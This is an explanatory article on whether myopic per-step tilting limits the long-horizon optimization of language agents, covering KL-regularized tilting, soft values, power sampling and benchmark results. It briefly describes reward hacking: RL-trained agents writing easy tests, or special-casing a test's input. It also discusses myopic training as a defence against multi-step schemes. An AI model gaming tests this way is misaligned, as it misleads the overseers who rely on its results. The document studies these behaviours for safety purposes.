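# Whether myopic per-step tilting limits the long-horizon optimization power of language agents

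## What per-step tilting is and what the dispute is about

A language agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly acting in an environment and reading the result. For example, a coding agent given a bug report edits a file, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Per-step tilting is one way to steer such an agent. At every step, it raises the probability of the options that score well while staying close to what the model would ordinarily do.

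Researchers disagree about how strongly per-step tilting can optimize over a long task when each step's score covers only that step's reward. Some argue that the agent cannot then pursue a distant goal coherently, because the score doesn't distinguish a good opening move from one that only brings immediate reward. Others reply that small changes at each step add up, and that foresight also comes from other sources, such as the model's own reasoning or learned estimates of what comes later.

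### Tilting a single choice

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from numerical rewards. One complete run of the coding agent, from bug report to final patch, is an episode, which consists of steps. A step can be defined as a token (a word or fragment of a word), a line of reasoning, or a whole turn that ends in an action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on safer training for agents, ends a step wherever a reward arrives or the environment returns something the agent could respond to. By that rule, an edit hundreds of tokens long is a single step if the agent receives no reward or feedback until the tests run. A step may bring a reward, such as the number of newly passing tests, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

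A policy gives each option at each step a probability. The base policy, π0, is the model's distribution before any steering. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) write the probability that a language model's base policy gives a response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Tilting multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the option's score and then rescales:

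π(a | s) = π0(a | s) × exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

Here s is the situation so far, a is an option, r(s, a) is its score, and Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The parameter β sets the strength, and a smaller β tilts harder. (Some papers put β on top of the fraction, which reverses this.)

Suppose the coding agent is equally likely to make either of two edits. One makes a failing test pass and earns reward 1, and the other earns 0. With β = 1, the weights are 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 and 0.5, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. At β = 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%, and at β = 0.1 the better edit is almost certain. The tilt multiplies the odds, so the result depends heavily on the base policy's probabilities. If the base policy makes the good edit one time in a hundred, β = 1 raises that only to about 2.7%, and an option with base probability zero stays at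 zero.

The exponential has a justification. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another: it averages, over the new policy's choices, the logarithm of new probability divided by old. For the 73/27 split it comes to 0.11 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The tilted policy is the one that maximizes expected reward minus β times this divergence. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, state this as a well-known result about RL with a KL penalty, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof that the maximizer is unique. The two edits show the trade. The tilt scores 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. Leaving the base policy alone scores 0.50, and always making the good edit scores only 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, since certainty costs 0.69 nats. (The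 0.62 is a small instance of the soft value, which becomes important once later steps enter.)

So the formula describes both a way to choose outputs at run time and the ideal endpoint of a common kind of training. Real training matches it only loosely. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers do not always apply an explicit KL penalty and rarely train to convergence, though the trained policy typically stays close to where it started.

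Best-of-n is a cruder method that gets similar results from sampling alone. It draws n samples from the base policy and keeps the one that scores highest. With the two edits and n = 2, it returns the good one 75% of the time, failing only when both draws are bad. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on its KL divergence from the base policy, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that best-of-n with a fixed n cannot in general approximate the tilted distribution, while a softened version converges to it as n grows.

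In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove that the divergence between the two methods, divided by sequence length, approaches zero as the sequence lengthens, if rewards add up over steps and each step depends on a limited stretch of context. However, n, the number of complete runs to choose from, has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.11 nats per step, a hundred-step episode requires about 60,000 runs, which is one good reason to steer step by step instead.

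The tilting formula can take different scores. Immediate-reward tilting uses the reward of the present step, while whole-episode tilting applies the same formula to complete episodes and uses the return as the score. An agent can stay close to the base policy at every step without being short-sighted. In the standard setting that *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes, the agent incurs a KL penalty at each step and still maximizes its expected return.

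### Three meanings of "myopic"

Arguments about myopic agents tend not to distinguish between a myopic score, myopic training and myopic reasoning. In practice, these don't always occur together, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a writer means.

A myopic score rates an option by its immediate result. For example, a coding agent might rank edits by the tests that pass right after each one. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, a greedy policy that always takes the action with the best local score. Immediate-reward tilting approaches this policy as β shrinks towards zero.

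Ordinary RL adjusts each action based on its own reward plus the rewards expected later, whereas myopic training leaves out the later ones. In one task that Farquhar and colleagues use, a model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that is graded on those tests. Ordinary RL also credits the test-writing turn with the code's later score, so the model can earn more reward by writing easy tests. Myopic training rewards the tests only for being valid and correct.

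Myopic reasoning is internal computation that takes no account of the future. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an AI alignment essay, calls this myopic cognition and warns that myopic training might not produce it.

Language models are the standard example of the gap. Their basic training task is to predict the next token, but doing this well can require looking further ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* observes that predicting the next move in a chess game takes some working out of how the opponent will reply. The essay argues that the training itself is also less myopic than it looks. In a transformer, the architecture behind these models, later positions in the text draw on computations made at earlier ones, so training shapes the earlier computations to serve later predictions too. After the words "The Eiffel Tower", for example, a model starts retrieving facts about the tower, although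 the next word is almost certainly "is". The essay also reports informal tests in which small models were trained with this influence blocked. Performance fell slightly at 117 million parameters and by more in larger models, but the essay gives no figures.

Other combinations are easy to build. A developer can train a coding agent on the outcomes of whole episodes and then tilt it at run time with a myopic score, so that the base policy accounts for later consequences that the score ignores. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, similarly distinguish training on the next token from generating text token by token, two processes that critics often conflate. A developer can also combine myopic training with a far-sighted score. Farquhar and colleagues do this by adding to each step's reward an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

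An agent that cares only about the present may still have reason to think about other times. In a thought experiment from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives an agent 1 point now but takes 10 points from every agent at time steps after the thousandth. An agent that knows it is at step five should press the button, but an agent that can't tell which step it is at should not press if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past the thousandth.

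### Measuring optimization power

Optimization power is how far an agent pushes long-run outcomes beyond what its base policy would reach. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure it.

The simplest measure is the gain in expected return, which is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 in the two-edit example. Users usually care about this gain, but its size depends on the task's units. If every test were worth ten points instead of one, the gain would be ten times as large.

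The KL divergence from the base policy measures how much optimization was applied more than how well it worked. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses it this way and proves that a policy with divergence K can raise expected reward by at most σ√(2K) when rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the base policy chooses without regard to them. Doubling this bound therefore takes four times the divergence. The same bound holds for the two edits, where σ is 0.5. It allows a gain of at most 0.236, and the tilt achieves 0.231.

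In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by rarity, meaning how small a target the agent hit among all the possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* restates this with a default distribution, as the probability of doing at least this well by default, expressed in bits. Reaching the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good.

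These measures can give very different results. Suppose half of a coding agent's ordinary episodes end in a quick patch, with a return of 9, and one in a thousand ends in a full repair, with a return of 10. The rest fail and return 0, including one in a thousand that only rewrites the comments. Now consider three steered agents that each always produce one kind of episode and otherwise behave like the base policy.

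| Agent | Gain in expected return | KL divergence (nats) | Rarity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always patches | +4.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Always repairs fully | +5.5 | 6.9 | 10 |
| Always rewrites comments | −4.5 | 6.9 | 0 |

If immediate-reward tilting confined an agent to patches, the limit would be mild measured by return but severe measured by rarity. Raising the value of a full repair from 10 to 1,000 would make the limit severe by return too, but would not change the rarity measure, which depends only on how outcomes are ranked. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this insensitivity to magnitude as a defect. It looks for a replacement that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, but finds none that also avoids arbitrary units and undue sensitivity to the worst outcome.

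All of these numbers are relative to a baseline, and the obvious baseline for a tilted agent is its base policy. The numbers then exclude any debugging skill the model had before steering, so tilting can add little even when the agent is strong. The numbers also depend on whose reward is measured. Huang and colleagues show that when the score is an imperfect proxy for what the user wants, best-of-n can produce worse results once n is large enough, even as the score keeps rising.

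### The two positions

Wang and colleagues argue most directly for a limit. They hold that step-by-step reasoning in language agents amounts to choosing greedily by local scores, which works well enough over short horizons but fails when early actions have delayed consequences. Their formal results concern the worst case. For any horizon of two or more steps, there are fully predictable environments in which the greedy agent earns nothing and the best policy earns an arbitrarily large reward. Keeping several candidate paths does not solve the problem if the same local score ranks them. Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of the limit and want to use it. Training that never credits an action with later rewards gives the agent no incentive to set up a multi-step scheme. The drawback they expect is that such an agent would also be unlikely to learn a good strategy whose value its overseers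 could not see.

The case against a limit is more scattered. Its contributors deny that local choice implies short-sighted behaviour, but few defend immediate-reward tilting itself. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* and *Open Problems with Myopia* argue that a model's cognition can include long-range reasoning even when its objective is short-sighted. Even Farquhar and colleagues grant that myopically trained agents can have policies that work over longer horizons, much as models trained on single tokens write coherent paragraphs. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026), a paper on the theory of text generation, analyses token-by-token choice when a final check, such as a set of unit tests, decides success. It values each candidate token by how the continuation is likely to fare.

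As that last case shows, the two sides disagree about how to score an action, though both accept choosing one step at a time. The lookahead that Wang and colleagues recommend still commits to a single action and then replans, but its score also includes simulated consequences. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that even whole-episode tilting can, in their setting, run step by step, as long as each step's weight includes a correction for what may follow. The disputed claim is about agents whose score leaves out that correction.

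## What each step would need to know to match tilting the whole episode

Per-step tilting matches whole-episode tilting if its formula includes one more number for each option, the soft value of the situation that the option leads to. The rest of the formula is the same as in immediate-reward tilting.

### Deriving the missing term

Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the ideal result of KL-penalized training is the tilted distribution over complete answers, whichever algorithm a developer uses. It takes a little more work to derive what this implies for the first step of a long episode.

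Suppose for now that the environment responds predictably. Probabilities multiply along an episode while rewards add up, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the whole-episode tilt splits up by step:

P(episode) = [π0(a1 | s1) × exp(r1/β)] × [π0(a2 | s2) × exp(r2/β)] × … / Z

Each bracket is the numerator of an immediate-reward tilt, so tilting every step separately differs from tilting the whole episode only in the denominator. Whole-episode tilting divides by a single constant Z, the same for every episode. Immediate-reward tilting rescales at every step, so it divides by Z(s1) × Z(s2) × …, which depends on the path. Z(s) is large in situations where good rewards are available, so immediate-reward tilting gives less probability to episodes that pass through those situations than the exact tilt does.

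To find the correct rule for the first step, add up the tilted probabilities of all the episodes that begin with a1. They share the first bracket. What remains is the base policy's average of exp(future return/β) after a1, and β times the logarithm of that average is the soft value, V. The same argument works from any later situation, which gives a rule for every step:

π(a | s) = π0(a | s) × exp((r(s, a) + V(s′))/β) / (a number that makes the probabilities sum to one)

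Here s′ is the situation after a. Deleting V(s′) gives immediate-reward tilting. At the last step nothing follows, so V(s′) is zero and the two rules agree. They also agree wherever V(s′) is the same for every option, because a constant added to every score cancels in the rescaling.

Suppose a coding agent's base policy is equally likely to patch a symptom or investigate the bug. The patch earns 1 and ends the episode. Investigating earns nothing itself, but the base policy then finds a fix worth 3 half of the time and otherwise gets 0. With β = 1, the soft value after investigating is log(0.5 × e³ + 0.5) ≈ 2.36. Immediate-reward tilting scores patching at 1 and investigating at 0, so the agent investigates 27% of the time. The exact rule scores investigating at 2.36 instead, so the agent investigates 80% of the time. Once the agent has investigated, both rules raise the chance of the fix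 from 50% to 95%. The expected return is 1.25 for the base policy, 1.50 with immediate-reward tilting and 2.48 with the exact rule.

The soft value in this example lies between the average future return, 1.5, and the best possible one, 3. It rises from 1.6 at β = 10 to 2.9 at β = 0.1 because V(s) is also the maximum, over tilted agents starting from s, of expected return minus β times the KL divergence. When β is small, the agent tilts hard and will almost certainly pick the fix, so the opportunity is worth nearly 3. The opportunity is worth less when β is large, because the agent tilts gently and will often miss the fix.

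A developer can compute soft values exactly by working backwards from the end of the episode, but only if the number of possible futures is small, which it never is for language models. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) writes out the exact next-token rule, which contains sums over every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of just ten tokens.

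### Luck that the agent can't steer

Real environments are less predictable than this. Tests fail at random, servers time out and users change their minds. The probability of an episode then depends on the environment's randomness as well as the agent's choices, so tilting whole episodes toward high return makes favorable environment outcomes more likely along with good actions. Servers rarely time out at a bad moment under the tilted distribution, and the agent's choices suit those conditions better than the real ones.

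Naive tilting can greatly reduce expected return. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure fix worth 2 and a gamble that yields 5 one time in five and otherwise nothing, so the gamble is worth 1 on average. The base policy picks each half of the time, and β = 1. Naive tilting gives the gamble a weight of 0.2 × e⁵ + 0.8 ≈ 30.5, against e² ≈ 7.4 for the sure fix, so the agent gambles 80% of the time. The gamble succeeds 97% of the time in the tilted distribution, but its actual chance of success is still one in five, so the agent's expected return is 1.2, compared with 1.5 for the base policy.

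The standard correction tilts only the agent's own choices. It holds the environment's probabilities fixed and looks for the policy with the highest expected return minus β times the KL divergence. Both policies face the same environment, so its probabilities cancel out of the divergence, and what remains is a penalty on each of the agent's choices. At the last step this is an ordinary single tilt. Working backwards from there, every earlier step is one too, with the following score for each option:

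score(s, a) = expected immediate reward + ordinary average of V(s′) over the environment's possible responses

The corrected rule therefore takes the exponential average over the agent's later choices and the ordinary average over chance. In the example, the sure fix now scores 2 and the gamble scores 1. The agent takes the sure fix 73% of the time, which raises its expected return to 1.73. The per-step KL penalty in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* leads to this rule.

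A developer can make the naive mistake without writing down a formula. If they run an agent many times, keep the highest-scoring episodes and train the model to imitate them, they also teach it to take gambles that happened to pay off.

When a language model writes text with no outside input, its own distribution governs every token, so outside luck doesn't affect the result. Text generation therefore allows a clean comparison between tilting each step and tilting the whole episode.

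### The same gap without any reward

Temperature controls how random a language model's output is. Sampling at a temperature of 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales, so an α above 1 favours the likelier tokens. Power sampling instead raises the probability of the complete text to the power α and rescales once over all texts.

Low-temperature sampling and power sampling are both forms of tilting. Raising p to the power α is the same as multiplying p by exp((α − 1) × log p), which is a tilt on log-probability with β = 1/(α − 1). A text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so we can treat each token's log-probability as an immediate reward and the text's log-probability as the return. Low-temperature sampling is then immediate-reward tilting, and power sampling is whole-episode tilting with the same base policy, score and β.

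Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) called per-token temperature scaling myopic in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*. In their example, a language model proposes "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" with probability 0.3 each, and something irrelevant with probability 0.1. Lowering the temperature ought to remove the irrelevant answers and leave the three actions equally likely. But two of the actions share a first word, so "tap" has probability 0.6 and "close" has 0.3. At α = 4, per-token scaling reduces the probability of "close door" to about 6%.

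Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove in general that low-temperature sampling does not sample from the power distribution (Proposition 1). Their proof compares the weight that each method gives a next token. A token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that continue from it. Low temperature raises this sum to the power α, while power sampling raises each text's probability to the power α before summing. Compared with low temperature, power sampling therefore favors tokens with a few very likely continuations over tokens with many unlikely ones. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a later paper with the same main title, note that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens.

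A small example shows how far apart they can be. Token a has probability 0.6 and leads to six completions, each giving a text with probability 0.1. Token b has probability 0.4 and leads to just one. With α = 4:

| | Token a | Token b |
|---|---|---|
| Low-temperature weight | 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 |
| Low-temperature probability | 84% | 16% |
| Power-sampling weight | 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 |
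| Power-sampling probability | 2% | 98% |

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, turn this into a step-by-step rule. According to their Theorem 3.1, the exact weight on a next token is its low-temperature weight times a future factor, ζ. This factor is the sum of the probabilities of all completions given that token, each raised to the power α. For token a it is 6 × (1/6)⁴ ≈ 0.0046, and for token b it is 1. Multiplying token a's low-temperature weight, 0.1296, by 0.0046 gives the 0.0006 in the table. When the future return is the log-probability of what follows, ζ = exp(V/β), where V is the soft value. On the last token, nothing is left to complete, so ζ is 1 for every option and the two methods coincide.

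None of this makes b the better choice. If the six completions after a are six wordings of one correct answer, power sampling will almost never produce that answer. Power sampling helps only to the extent that a model's most likely individual texts tend to be correct. Ji and colleagues give a favourable example, in which a model working out 2 + 2 starts by guessing with probability 0.6 and by planning with probability 0.4. It is right 55% of the time after guessing and 95% after planning, so ordinary sampling gives the right answer 71% of the time. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling raises this to 74% and power sampling to 86%.

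### What the missing term is worth on benchmarks

Summing over all completions is infeasible, so power sampling has to be approximated in practice. Karan and Du use a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method that extends the text by a block of 192 tokens, then tries to revise it. Each revision attempt picks a random position, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule based on the model's own probabilities. The method makes ten such attempts before moving on to the next block. On competition mathematics problems, it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

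Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. They take the eight most likely candidates for the next stretch of text, sample eight continuations of each, and measure how probable those continuations are. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this takes 0.22 minutes per mathematics problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for MCMC.

Both papers compare power sampling with low-temperature sampling and with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard RL method for training models to reason. The GRPO models were trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, whereas power sampling needs neither training nor an answer checker. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single answer on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA (difficult science questions), with α = 4.

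| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling, MCMC | Power sampling, estimated ζ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 60.4 | 53.7 |
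| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

Power sampling beats low temperature in every row, so the future term helps. But on these tasks, low temperature, the myopic method, achieves roughly 60% to 80% of the improvement that MCMC power sampling makes over ordinary sampling.

RL with GRPO beats power sampling on MATH500, which is closest to its training problems, but does worse on programming. Karan and Du's most striking win over GRPO is on HumanEval with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, where power sampling scores 73.2% and GRPO scores 13.4%. But the model scores 21.3% without RL, so that GRPO run made it worse at programming. Low-temperature sampling alone scores 58.5%.

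There are also exceptions where power sampling scores lower than a simpler method. With DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA, Ji and colleagues report 43.0% for low temperature and 36.4% for their power sampling. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their power sampling scores 75.8%, while majority voting, which samples 16 answers and returns the most common one, scores 78.9%. Voting counts different routes to the same answer together, which power sampling fails to do for token a in the example above.

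Power sampling's advantage over low temperature is clearest on a model that RL has already sharpened. Ji and colleagues found that, for a DeepSeek model trained with GRPO, low temperature cut the MATH500 score from 49.2% to 41.2%, while power sampling raised it to 50.2%.

A sampler can also supply the missing term without looking ahead. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, among proposal rules that ignore future tokens, a temperature of 1/α is the best for its method. With that rule, the only correction needed is the product of the local normalizers along the path, the same product that separates immediate-reward tilting from the exact tilt. Its program writes several drafts in parallel at low temperature and tracks this product for each one. When a few drafts' products come to dominate, it copies the drafts with large products and drops the others.

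With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, this scores 71.5% and takes 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while MCMC scores 70.6% and takes 28 times as long. The model writes each draft myopically, and selecting among the drafts substitutes for foresight.

### Harder problems, and the few choices that matter

These gains do not carry over reliably to harder mathematics. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) tried the MCMC method on problems from AIME, a demanding American competition for school students. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO. On the 120 problems from 2022 to 2025, GRPO training raised the share solved in one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%.

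Power sampling helped little or not at all. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always taking the most likely token, which is the most myopic rule. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling scored below both alternatives in both years. It did help on MATH500, but recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RL across three models.

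Part of the contrast with the earlier papers comes from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues set ordinary sampling to a temperature of 0.6, which already includes some of the sharpening that the earlier papers attribute to low temperature. The sampler also handled long answers badly. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. A method that favours likely text is prone to repetition because each repeat makes the next one more predictable.

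Another possibility is that the sampler never got close to its target distribution. Zhou and colleagues argue that randomly chosen revision points are usually poor. The choice of proof strategy, for instance, tends to come near the start of an answer, and a random cut in a long text rarely lands that early. Their version cuts where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly increases.

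They did find gains on the 2026 AIME. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low-temperature sampling solved 6.4% of the problems, Karan and Du's sampler solved 9.5%, and the improved sampler solved 13.1%. These are averages over 64 runs, but a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 6.4% and 13.1% is about two problems. The two papers suggest that the exact tilt can help on hard problems, but that current samplers often fail to achieve that benefit.

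Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that few decisions separate the trained model from its base. They ran both models on the same text, using the trained model's token wherever the models' most likely next tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else. The trained model's tokens made up about 4% of the output. This hybrid solved 18.4% of the AIME problems, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% interval, 77% to 109%). On MATH500, it recovered at least 86% of the gain for each of the three model pairs.

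Replacing a few tokens nearly doubled the average answer length, from 3,248 tokens for the base model to 6,217 for the hybrid. Just forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points.

Most of those replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and simple rules could not reproduce their benefit. Forcing in the word "Wait" at fixed kinds of position lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Using the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement helped only slightly, giving 14.7%, so knowing where to intervene was not enough without the trained model's choice of token.

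The exact rule could explain the sparseness. Soft value changes a choice only where it differs between the options, and many tokens in a calculation carry out what earlier tokens have settled. If this explanation is right, an agent might need good foresight at only a few of its steps, but the experiment cannot establish this. The trained model learned from correct final answers, while power sampling uses the base model's own likelihoods, so the two differ in what they score as well as in how far ahead the score reaches. The hybrid also has to run the trained model at every position to find where the models disagree.

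### Scoring unfinished text

Another common way to steer text generation is with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. At each step, the program uses the reward model to score the text so far plus each candidate token, then tilts toward tokens with higher scores. To match tilting the whole episode, these scores would need to reflect how the finished text is likely to score. Rashid and colleagues prove that if the reward model has trained only on complete answers, its scores for unfinished ones can be arbitrary.

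The problem lies in the training objective, which compares only the scores of complete answers and pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. If an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, training determines the total but not how it is divided among them. In the extreme case that Rashid and colleagues describe, every token scores zero except the last, which carries the whole reward. Tilting on such scores leaves the base policy unchanged until the final token, when all the earlier tokens have already been chosen.

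Tilting each step would reproduce the whole-episode tilt exactly if the same total were divided differently, with each token scored by its immediate reward plus the change in soft value it causes. These changes add up to a constant for any given prompt, so complete answers would rank as before and the training objective would not change. Whether a per-step score is myopic therefore depends on how it spreads the return over the steps, and preferences between complete answers contain no information about that.

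Training on complete texts allows a reward model to give partial texts any score, but a real network may still generalize sensibly from complete texts to partial ones. Rashid and colleagues checked this with 40 pairs of summaries, some complete and some cut off at a quarter, half or three quarters of their length. Two people judged which summary in each pair looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs but on only 43% to 50% of the shortened ones, which is no better than chance. These percentages are rough because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

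To fix this, they also train the reward model on unfinished answers, labelling each one by whether the full answer won or lost. On a summarization task, this method earned an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for an earlier method that used a complete-text reward model and 2.41 for full RL training of the language model. In English-to-German translation, the earlier method lowered the average quality score from 31.7 to 29.4, while the new one raised it to 33.2, though the margins of error overlap. The new rule still does not match the exact tilt, and Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that such a reward model can rank the opening of the best answer below that of a worse one.

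## Where tilting on immediate reward goes wrong

In the earlier example of patching or investigating a bug, tilting on immediate reward still did better than the base policy, but it can also do much worse.

Suppose a coding agent has two ways to respond to a failing test. Option A adds a special case for the test's exact input, so one test passes now and nothing improves later. Option B rewrites the faulty parser, so no test passes now but ten pass at the next step. A returns 1 and B returns 10. The base policy picks each half the time, so its expected return is 5.5.

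With β = 1, immediate-reward tilting compares a score of 1 with a score of 0. The probability of A rises to 73%, and the expected return falls to 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 10 ≈ 3.4. Whole-episode tilting compares 1 with 10, so the agent almost always picks B and earns almost 10. Tilting harder makes the immediate version worse:

| β | Chance of A, immediate tilting | Expected return, immediate tilting | Expected return, whole-episode tilting |
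|---|---|---|---|
| No tilting | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 52% | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 62% | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 73% | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Whether immediate-reward tilting helps or hurts depends on how well immediate reward predicts the return. If the agent's later behaviour stays fixed, a small increase in 1/β changes the expected return at a rate equal to the covariance between immediate reward and return across the options. The covariance is positive when options with higher immediate reward also tend to have higher returns. In the trap, the covariance is −2.25 with no tilting, so raising 1/β from 0 to 0.1 (β = 10) lowers the expected return by about 0.225. If the parser rewrite eventually led to only half a test's worth of reward, the covariance would be positive and the same tilt would help. Passing tests is usually a reasonable guide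 to a working program, so a coding agent would probably meet traps mainly when it has to choose between a shortcut and groundwork.

A good base policy gives some protection. If it already picks the rewrite 99% of the time, tilting at β = 1 lowers the expected return only from 9.91 to 9.76. At β = 0.1, however, the tilt outweighs the base policy, and the expected return drops to about 1.04.

When all the reward comes at the end of an episode, immediate-reward tilting changes only the last step.

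### Three propositions about greedy choice

Wang and colleagues prove three worst-case propositions about such traps. Their greedy agent ranks options by a local score, which may be the immediate reward or another measure of how good a single step looks.

Proposition 3.1 states that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Its proof uses a single decision between an option that never leads to a reward and one that gives a reward of M at the next step. Neither option gives an immediate reward, and the local score favours the first, so the greedy agent gets 0 instead of M. Because M can be any size, the loss has no upper bound.

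The proof assumes that the score favors the bad option. If the score were the immediate reward, both options would score 0, and tilting would leave the base policy unchanged. An agent with an even base policy would then earn M/2 on average. Giving the bad option a small immediate reward, as in the parser example, closes this gap in the proof. The greedy agent then earns 1 instead of 0, and its loss can still be arbitrarily large.

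Proposition 3.2 extends the result to beam search, which keeps several partial paths at each step and drops the rest. In the proof, the beam holds B paths, and the agent faces B + 1 decoys with a score of 1 and one good option with a score of 0. The decoys fill the beam, so the search discards the good option before its reward arrives.

A beam wide enough to keep all ten options would avoid this particular trap, but keeping every path soon becomes impossible, because ten options per step give a million paths after six steps. The ranking matters more than the number of candidates. Best-of-n on complete episodes ranks them by a return that includes M, so it could escape the trap with only a few samples if the base policy takes the good option reasonably often.

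According to Proposition 3.3, one step of lookahead can succeed where both of these methods fail. In the two-option environment, the agent simulates each option and adds the reward that follows it. The totals are 0 and M, so it chooses correctly. In a two-step problem, this simulation supplies the small-β limit of the future term that immediate-reward tilting lacks.

Lookahead has a similar weakness at greater distances. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues construct environments where every important reward comes just after the agent's lookahead ends. If an agent adds up rewards over k steps in an episode of H steps, its loss can be at least ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ times the largest single reward, where the brackets mean rounding down. In a 100-step episode, an agent that looks three steps ahead can miss 24 maximum-size rewards. This proof also relies on a misleading score to break ties between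 options that look equal within the lookahead.

These results all show that bad environments are possible. We need experiments to find out how often agents encounter them.

### Following links in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on question answering over a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. The agent starts at something named in the question and follows links until it reaches an answer. To find the country where a film's director was born, for example, it should go from the film to the director, then to the birthplace and the country. A link from the film to the country where it was filmed looks relevant at the first step but leads to the wrong answer.

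The researchers gave the agent a section of the graph that always contained a route to the correct answer, and listed the available moves at each point. Missing facts therefore could not cause a failure. Within each comparison they kept the model and the surrounding agent software fixed and changed only the way of choosing moves:

- Single step takes the move with the highest local score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total of local scores.
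- Lookahead simulates two steps from each candidate move, choosing greedily within the simulation, and adds up the local scores.
- FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), their own method, runs 16 simulations of up to three steps before each move.

FLARE is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation. A language model proposes up to eight candidate moves at each point. The model also judges the simulated routes by comparing whole routes, without adding up scores for their steps. FLARE values a move by averaging the judgements of all the routes that pass through it. The agent then makes the best first move and plans again from its new position.

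The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on three datasets. Most CWQ questions need two to four links, and WebQSP questions need one or two. GrailQA tests how well agents handle unfamiliar combinations of relations. Each figure is averaged over four models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) and two frameworks, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph.

| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
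|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
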